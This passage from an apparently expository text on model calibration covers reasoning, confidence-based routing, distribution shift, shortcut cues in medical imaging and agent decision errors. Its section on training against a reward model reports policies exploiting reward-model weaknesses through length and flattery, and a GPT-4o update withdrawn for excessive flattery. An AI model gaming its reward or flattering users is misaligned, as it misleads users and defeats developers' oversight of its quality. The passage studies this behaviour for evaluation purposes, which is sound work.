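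Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to exploring alternatives and backtracking, because calibration worsened when they removed these parts from the reasoning. But the ordinary models also reasoned step by step before stating their confidence, so the experiment compares long reasoning with short reasoning, not with a fast judgement.

Reasoning can make the probability a model assigns to its answer a worse guide to whether that answer is right. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested models that answer questions about images. Without reasoning, answer probabilities often ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other method tested. After reasoning, this ranking was less reliable, even where accuracy improved. In one example, a model read a length as 3 inches instead of 2, both with and without reasoning, but its confidence rose sharply as the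 reasoning approached the wrong answer.

Welch and colleagues give the explanation mentioned earlier, that the reasoning has already settled the answer. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained a good way to rank answers, and often a better one with reasoning. To compare quick and slow confidence, a tester can therefore use option probabilities for the quick answer and agreement among samples for the slow one.

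More reasoning can also make a model overconfident. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, had models judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Models that reasoned were right 48.7% of the time, and larger reasoning budgets made their calibration worse. Letting a model search for evidence raised accuracy to 89.3%, so the models evidently lacked information that reasoning could not supply.

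*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning, and found that expected calibration error (ECE) grew with more reasoning. Since accuracy on these questions is zero by selection, the ECE equals the average confidence. The result shows that models became more confident in their wrong answers to these questions, but not that their calibration worsened overall.

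### Using confidence to decide when to reason

Reasoning takes time and money, so many systems use it only for some questions. In the simplest design, the model answers at once, and the system sends the question to a slower process if the model's confidence is below a threshold. This works if the low-confidence questions are ones that the slower process can answer better.

He and Feng (2026), in *When to Think Deeply*, tested this on 5,000 mathematics problems. The quick answers came from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained or prompted to give only the answer, and the slow ones from a separate reasoning model, OpenR1-Distill-7B. The quick model was right on 47.9% of the problems. They then replaced its answers on 410 problems, chosen in four ways. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

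| How the 410 problems were chosen | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 55 | 112 | −57 |
| Smallest gap between the scores of the top two continuations | 47 | 50 | −3 |
| Lowest probability of the quick answer | 87 | 71 | +16 |
| Learned controller | 111 | 60 | +51 |

The random choice shows that a slower answer isn't necessarily better. It implies that the slow model would have been right on only about 34% of all the problems. This is surprisingly low for a reasoning model, since half of the problems are grade-school level. Unfinished or unreadable answers may be part of the reason.

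Choosing by low probability did better than choosing at random, but the net gain of 16 among 158 changed results could be due to chance (McNemar's statistic is 1.6). On the harder half of the problems, choosing this way lowered accuracy from 35.6% to 35.4%. The slow model often can't solve the low-confidence problems either.

The learned controller therefore estimates the benefit of reasoning directly. He and Feng ran both models on training problems and taught the controller to predict, from the question, the quick answer and the quick model's confidence, how much the slow answer would improve the result and what it would cost. The system reasons further when

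expected improvement − λ × expected cost ≥ threshold

where λ sets the importance of cost. This raised accuracy to 48.9%, a small gain that is unlikely to be chance (McNemar's statistic is 15.2). The average output grew from about 5 tokens (pieces of text) to 519, although the system used the slow model on only 8.2% of the problems.

Routing by confidence does not catch a confident shortcut. In the two-hospital example, suppose the system sends every X-ray with a confidence below 0.9 to a slower process. The model that uses both the shadow and the scanner mark has a confidence of 0.826 when they conflict, so the system sends on exactly the cases in which the mark may be misleading. The mark-only model has a confidence of 0.95 in every answer, so the system never sends on any of its X-rays. At the new hospital, the system accepts all of that model's answers, half of which are wrong.

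Lowering λ or allowing more reasoning doesn't help if the threshold depends only on confidence. The system must also send a random sample of confident answers to the slower process. At the new hospital, a sample of 20 would contain about ten errors, instead of the one that a confidence of 0.95 implies. The slower process must examine the lung itself, because it will confirm the errors if it also relies on the scanner mark.

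## When quick judgements hold up on new data

A quick judgement can hold up under one kind of change in the data but not another. Images may become harder to read, some answers may become more or less common, cases may come from a new source, or a cue may stop correlating with the answer. Another system may also start producing inputs designed to score well. Accuracy, calibration and error ranking don't always get worse together, so a tester should measure all three.

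### Blurred, noisy and cloudy images

The simplest change degrades the image but leaves the objects and the correct answers unchanged. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made an early large comparison of how confidence behaves on degraded images. They applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to two standard image collections. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images kept the ECE low under mild but not strong distortion. Deep ensembles performed best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

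These networks are small by current standards, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) on satellite and aerial images. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output. Then they added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity.

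The error-ranking score is the error rate averaged over every possible confidence cut-off, minus what a perfect ranking would achieve, so 0 is ideal. An uninformative confidence would score approximately −a ln a, where a is the accuracy. The last column of the table gives this value.

| Test images | Accuracy | Ranking score (0 is ideal) | Score of uninformative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
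| Cloud, grade 3 | 34% | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 15% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Motion blur, grade 5 | 47% | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Ranking clean images by confidence closed about three quarters of the gap between an uninformative ranking and a perfect one. It closed half the gap at cloud grade 3 and less than a third at grade 5, so the ranking became much worse but was still somewhat informative. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that a system cannot avoid confident errors by setting aside low-confidence cases. They also report that setting aside the least confident 10% of cases no longer raised accuracy at high grades. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because when accuracy is 15%, setting aside 10% of cases could raise it by less than two percentage points even with a perfect ranking.

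Calibration worsened more. Average ECE was below 0.04 on clean images, but at cloud grade 3 it was 0.40 for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 0.24 for those trained on ordinary photographs, almost always because of overconfidence. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images left these figures almost unchanged, at 0.40 and 0.25. A classifier based on Gaussian processes, which builds uncertainty into the model, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

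Good calibration on clean images was also little help in choosing an encoder. The encoders' ECE on clean images had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with their ECE at cloud grade 3, compared with 0.39 for accuracy. With only 16 encoders, neither figure is precise, but Lehmann and colleagues found the same decline with all three kinds of damage.

They suggest a reason for the difference between the two groups. When the images got worse, the activations of the satellite encoders changed less than those of the others, so the classifier may have had little evidence that the images were degraded. This is a correlation across a few encoders, and one of them, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all despite its stable activations. At the highest grade, clouds cover the whole image, and perhaps nobody could name what lies beneath. If so, the errors are excusable, but the classifier still shouldn't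 have been so confident.

### A different mix of answers

If the new data differ only in how common each answer is, such as the share of patients who are sick, a model stays as accurate among the sick and among the healthy as before, and ranks the sick above the healthy just as well. Its stated probabilities become inaccurate, but the label-shift correction fixes them.

Confidence can also become less useful for telling errors from correct predictions. In the two-hospital example, when the share of sick patients falls to 20%, the shadow-only model's "healthy" predictions are right far more often than its "disease" predictions, but it assigns both the same confidence. The correction raises the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.5 to 0.80.

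In real data, the frequencies of the answers rarely change on their own. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied eight tasks. The frequencies changed in four of them, and in each of those the scanner, population, location or type of image changed too. Correcting for the frequencies can fix only part of such a change.

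### A new hospital, camera or region

Some benchmarks test a model on data from a source not used in its training. The table shows the results that *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports for ordinary training.

| Task and new source | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
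| Tumour tissue, new hospital (Camelyon17) | 86.8% | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| Animal species, new camera traps (iWildCam) | 77.5% | 0.150 | 0.036 |
| Land use, new regions (FMoW) | 52.3% | 0.419 | 0.057 |

On the satellite images of land use, the model was correct about half the time, but its average confidence was about 94%. Temperature scaling helped much more here than with the cloudy images. This may be because the usual validation images for these benchmarks also come from new sources or later periods, so the fitted temperature may already account for such a change. A tester with data from several sources can do the same by keeping one source out of training and fitting the temperature on it.

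In a yes/no task such as recognising tumours, temperature scaling doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. So although it halved the expected calibration error (ECE) at the new hospital, it didn't make the wrong answers any easier to find.

Zhang and colleagues propose removing fine detail from some training images, because such detail often differs between sources. They also block training steps that would worsen calibration on familiar data. Their method lowered the ECE at the new hospital to 0.024. Mixup, an older and simpler method that trains on blends of two images, reached 0.026.

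In a broader study, Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models and compared five training methods and ten ways of recalibrating the results. The most effective step for a single model was to add photographs of textures unrelated to the task, such as fabric, to the labelled data used for recalibration. Adding photographs equal in number to about 10% of the calibration data worked well. This improved calibration on the new sources in all eight tasks, with every recalibration method they used, but often worsened it on familiar data.

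The likely explanation is that a model gives textures confident answers that can't be right, so the fitted correction lowers its confidence in general. This improves calibration when accuracy falls and worsens it when accuracy doesn't. It would also explain why textures often made calibration worse for groups of models, since averaging their answers already lowers confidence.

Starting from a large pretrained network instead of training from scratch also improved calibration on both familiar and new data, as did using a group of three models instead of one. For these groups, recalibrating each model before averaging worked better on new sources, but recalibrating the average often worked better on familiar ones.

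### Accuracy on the line

A developer usually picks the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found good support for this habit. They compared the accuracy of many models on familiar and new data and found that the results lay close to a straight line on a suitable scale:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

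Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and a and b depend on the two datasets. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 80% accuracy on familiar data would have 63% on new data, and one with 95% would have 87%. Both models get worse, but their ranking stays the same. The pattern held for newly collected photographs of familiar objects, satellite images and camera traps. It was much weaker for tumour tissue from a new hospital and for some artificial distortions.

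An earlier paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), supports the same conclusion. It compared ordinary training with methods designed to work on new sources, and across seven datasets, carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best of them. If shortcuts were a common cause of failure, one would expect methods designed to avoid them to do better, and gains on familiar data to carry over less reliably.

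Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reply that the benchmarks don't test for this. A shortcut reduces accuracy on new data only if the relation between cue and answer changes enough, and they argue that in many popular datasets it doesn't. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a proper test needs new data in which the cue's relation to the answer reverses or becomes much noisier. Benchmarks that meet this condition don't show the strong positive line. In the two-hospital example, the models that use the scanner mark are more accurate than the others at the first hospital and less accurate at the second, so the line would slope downwards.

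Pooling can also hide cases where models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse on new data. Suppose one such model scores 10 points higher than a less accurate model on 60% of the new cases and 5 points lower on the other 40%. Its overall score is 4 points higher, so the losses don't show. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes OODSelect, a method that searches the new data for such cases. In widely used benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues found subsets, sometimes more than half of the new data, where models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy. A search through many subsets can turn up this pattern by chance, so a tester who uses OODSelect should confirm the result on models that were not used in the search.

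The two sides partly answer different questions. The line was fitted to the changes that benchmark builders happened to collect, and many users will meet similar ones. Benchmarks chosen because shortcuts do harm on them can't show how common that harm is. Someone who suspects that a particular cue will fail has to test that cue, because a line fitted to other changes is weak evidence about it.

### When the cue stops going with the answer

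The clearest results come from data in which researchers control the cue. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) used pictures of digits whose colour correlated positively with the answer at two sites and negatively at a third. The methods tested kept high accuracy at the first two sites and did poorly at the third. Adding another training site with a positive correlation didn't help, but adding one with a negative correlation brought accuracy at the worst site close to the typical level. More data sources therefore help only if the cue relates to the answer differently in some of them.

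Strengthening the cue can improve a model's accuracy while making it worse on data without the cue. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) trained a model to find buses and trucks in images where colour was linked to vehicle type. When the strength of this link rose from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but the standard detection score for trucks fell by 21% on images without the link.

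Unlabelled images from the new source may not solve the problem. Many methods use them to make the model's activations similar for both sources, but this can match the backgrounds instead of the birds. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that some such methods did worse than ordinary training. Its own method, which prepares the model for a range of possible new sources, improved accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on the waterbird photographs and 49.5% on CelebA, but by only 6.6% on coloured digits.

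Large pretrained models can fail in the same way. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested vision-language models on image questions built around misleading cues, and the best model scored 37.9%. Because the questions were chosen for their cues, this score shows that the weakness exists but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

A model's high confidence is weak evidence that its answers will stay correct after this kind of change. A model can even become most confident in its wrong answers, as Laya did when Azizi and colleagues swapped the names of its options.

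### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Labels for new data are often expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence alone. The simplest estimate is the average confidence, which is right if the model is still calibrated on the new data. On the cloudy satellite images, this estimate would have been roughly 24 to 40 points too high at grade 3.

In 2022, Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed a better method called average thresholded confidence:

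1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled familiar data. Suppose it is 83%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 17% of these cases fall below. Suppose it is 0.62.
3. Count how many unlabelled new cases fall below the same threshold. If 30% do, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

The confidences don't have to be accurate as probabilities, because the threshold corrects for a constant degree of overconfidence. But the method assumes that when accuracy falls, confidence falls by a matching amount. In the paper's tests, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

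A shortcut breaks the assumption. The mark-only model is equally confident in every answer at both hospitals, so no threshold reveals the fall in its accuracy. The model that uses both the mark and the shadow is slightly less confident at the new hospital, because the two conflict more often there. But its average confidence falls only from 0.95 to 0.91, while its accuracy drops from 95% to 50%.

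Garg and colleagues show that no method can work for every possible change. The same set of unlabelled images is compatible with different correct answers, so any estimate must assume something about how images and answers are related.

Baek and colleagues published a related method in 2022 that uses agreement between models, which can be measured without labels. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree tends to follow the same line. But this method also depends on accuracy following a line, and models that share a shortcut agree when they are wrong.

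A small labelled sample is therefore more useful than a sophisticated estimate made without labels. A hundred randomly chosen cases from the new hospital, once labelled, give the model's accuracy there to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to tell 95% from 50%. Between such checks, a fall in the unlabelled estimate is a reason to investigate, but a steady estimate is only weak evidence that accuracy has held up.

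### X-rays and tissue samples from other hospitals

Medical imaging provides the best-known cases of a good score that didn't carry over to data from another source. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained networks to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from these two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

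About 34% of the training X-rays from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. In the pooled data from these two sources, Mount Sinai therefore supplied about nine tenths of the pneumonia cases but only about a fifth of the other X-rays. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would have given an AUROC of 0.86. The networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly, partly from signs such as the metal tokens that Ye and colleagues mention.

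The network still performed far above chance in Indiana, so it had learned something about the disease, but the pooled figure doesn't show how much. A tester can remove this particular advantage by calculating the AUROC separately within each hospital, because a cue that is the same for every patient in a hospital can't help rank those patients.

Early collections of COVID-19 X-rays were a more extreme case, because they often took the positive cases from one source and the negative cases from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such collections. The AUROC was about 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the same sources and between 0.70 and 0.76 on X-rays from elsewhere. Attribution maps and edited images suggested that the networks were using cues outside the lungs, such as text markers. Random splitting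 hadn't revealed the problem because the same markers appeared in the training and test data.

More recently, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained transformers to recognise tumour tissue. The accuracy of one, ViT-Small, fell from 92.3% on the validation images to 82.4% at the test hospital, and its ECE rose from 0.067 to 0.163. The other two also became less accurate and more overconfident.

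A different loss function, designed to discourage extreme confidence, lowered ViT-Small's ECE at the test hospital from 0.163 to 0.092, but it also lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 72.9%. A hospital that chose the version with the lower ECE would get about 50% more errors. If it has labeled local cases, it would do better to recalibrate the more accurate version on them.

No method of improving calibration worked for every kind of medical image in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, which included mammograms, chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and tissue samples. One method adjusted confidence according to how far an image's activations in the network were from those of the calibration images. It substantially improved calibration on mammograms from a different scanner, hardly affected it on chest X-rays, and worsened it on tissue samples when combined with some recalibration methods.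 Starting from a large pretrained network was more dependable.

Neither of these newer studies establishes how many of the errors come from shortcuts. A change of scanner or staining can also cause errors by making the core features harder to read. To separate the two causes, a hospital would need paired edits or a comparison by group.

### Training a model against the score

Developers train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. These responses are a special kind of new data for the reward model, because if it has a weakness, training rewards the policy for exploiting it.

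Reward models have several well-documented weaknesses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that longer responses accounted for much of the rise in reward during training, and that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the measured improvement. On the 2024 benchmark RM-Bench, leading reward models chose the better response only 46.6% of the time when the worse one had the more attractive style, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Sharma et al. (2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written response that agrees with a user's mistaken belief to a correct one.

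Such weaknesses matter more once a system optimises against them. Suppose that a reward model judges 99% of responses correctly but gives its highest score to the other 1%, which are flattering and wrong. Its accuracy and calibration look excellent on randomly sampled responses. A developer then samples n responses to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one is flattering and wrong is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 100. With 100 samples, most of the selected responses are therefore ones that the reward model misjudges with the most confidence.

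Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this process in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Since asking people about every response would have been too expensive, a large reward model stood in for human judgement. The researchers used its judgements to train smaller reward models and then optimised policies against those. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the policy picks the best of n responses, the large model's score follows

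R = d × (α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The score peaks at d = α/2β. With larger reward models or more training data, the policy could go further before the score fell. The curve describes agreement with another model, so the peak may lie elsewhere for real people.

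Ordinary checks can miss the problem in a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had limited flattery. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

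A developer should have people label fresh pairs of responses from the current policy at several points during training. If the reward model's accuracy falls on these pairs while its scores keep rising, the policy is probably exploiting a cue. Recalibrating on the original pairs doesn't help, because they include few or no responses that exploit the cue.

### Agents that read correctly and act wrongly

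Models like Jev can also choose the next step of an agent, a program that acts repeatedly and reads the results. Each action changes the model's next input, so the model keeps receiving new states. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked whether models in such loops choose wrong actions because they misread the state. They took 19,663 recorded states from household and cooking simulations, customer service, web navigation and other tasks. For each state, the model chose an action and separately answered factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded.

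| System | All facts right | Action right | Action wrong when all facts are right | Action wrong when a fact is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 83.3% | 76.3% | 20.8% | 38.1% |
| Eikos-27B | 85.0% | 79.5% | 18.7% | 30.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.8% | 81.1% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-6.1 (reasons first) | 94.3% | 88.4% | 10.5% | 29.9% |

For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions occurred on states where the model had answered every factual question correctly. This share is high partly because the models read most states correctly. Misreading a state nearly doubled the risk of a wrong action for Jev and nearly tripled it for GPT-6.1.

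Li and colleagues calculated the shortest route to the goal in the three simulators and found that between 5% and 42% of a system's "wrong" actions were as good as the listed answers. Many others added only one step. The factual questions may also have left out something the decision required.

The researchers wrote 1,200 states in which four facts and an ordered list of rules determine the action. The model has to apply the first rule whose condition is true. Jev read the facts almost perfectly, but how accurately it chose the action depended on how it received the facts.

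| What Jev received | Right action |
|---|---|
| The history of events | 79.1% |
| The history and a list of irrelevant facts | 75.1% |
| The history and a list of the relevant facts | 97.4% |
| The history and Jev's own answers about the facts | 96.8% |
| A list of all the facts, without the history | 100% |

Jev could read the facts and apply the rules, but it often failed when it had to do both in one pass. In 125 of its 251 errors on the plain history, it skipped a rule that applied and followed a later one whose condition was also true. In 103, it acted on a true fact that no rule mentioned. This second kind of error resembles a shortcut, because Jev followed an attractive cue instead of the evidence that should have decided the answer. Such errors were the main problem for another model, Clef, whose accuracy rose by 33 points when the researchers removed the irrelevant facts.

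The same gap appeared in the customer-service tasks when the researchers changed one field in a customer's record so that the company's policy required a different action. Jev, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but in 83 matched cases they changed their action only 22% to 57% of the time.

When the rules are explicit, the best remedy is to ask the model for the facts and let ordinary code apply the rules. Using Jev's answers, the code chose the right action in 99.6% of the generated states. Open tasks are harder to fix. On the household tasks, giving Jev a list of relevant facts raised its accuracy by only 5.3 points, while giving it the next sub-goal raised accuracy by 16.3 points. Jev identified that sub-goal correctly in only two thirds of the states, so it couldn't reliably supply the sub-goal itself.

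Calibration varied widely between systems. Cygnet, whose design includes a calibration step, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.026, and Jev had an ECE of 0.068. Gemma was overconfident, with an average confidence of 98%, an accuracy of 79% and an ECE of 0.191. Vega-27B was underconfident, with an average confidence of 51%, an accuracy of 78% and an ECE of 0.266. A confidence threshold that works for one of these models may therefore not work for another.

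Jev's confidence was good enough to decide when to ask it again. On the generated states, the researchers repeated the request only when Jev's confidence was below 0.7, and included Jev's own factual answers in the second request. This required a second request for 38% of the states and raised accuracy from 79.1% to 93.2%, which was most of the gain from repeating every request.

Asking a second fast model would help less on the hardest cases. On 141 of the recorded states, all 14 reasonably accurate fast systems answered the factual questions correctly but chose a wrong action. If their errors had been independent, there would have been no such states. GPT-6.1, which reasons before answering, chose correctly on 40% of those 141 states.
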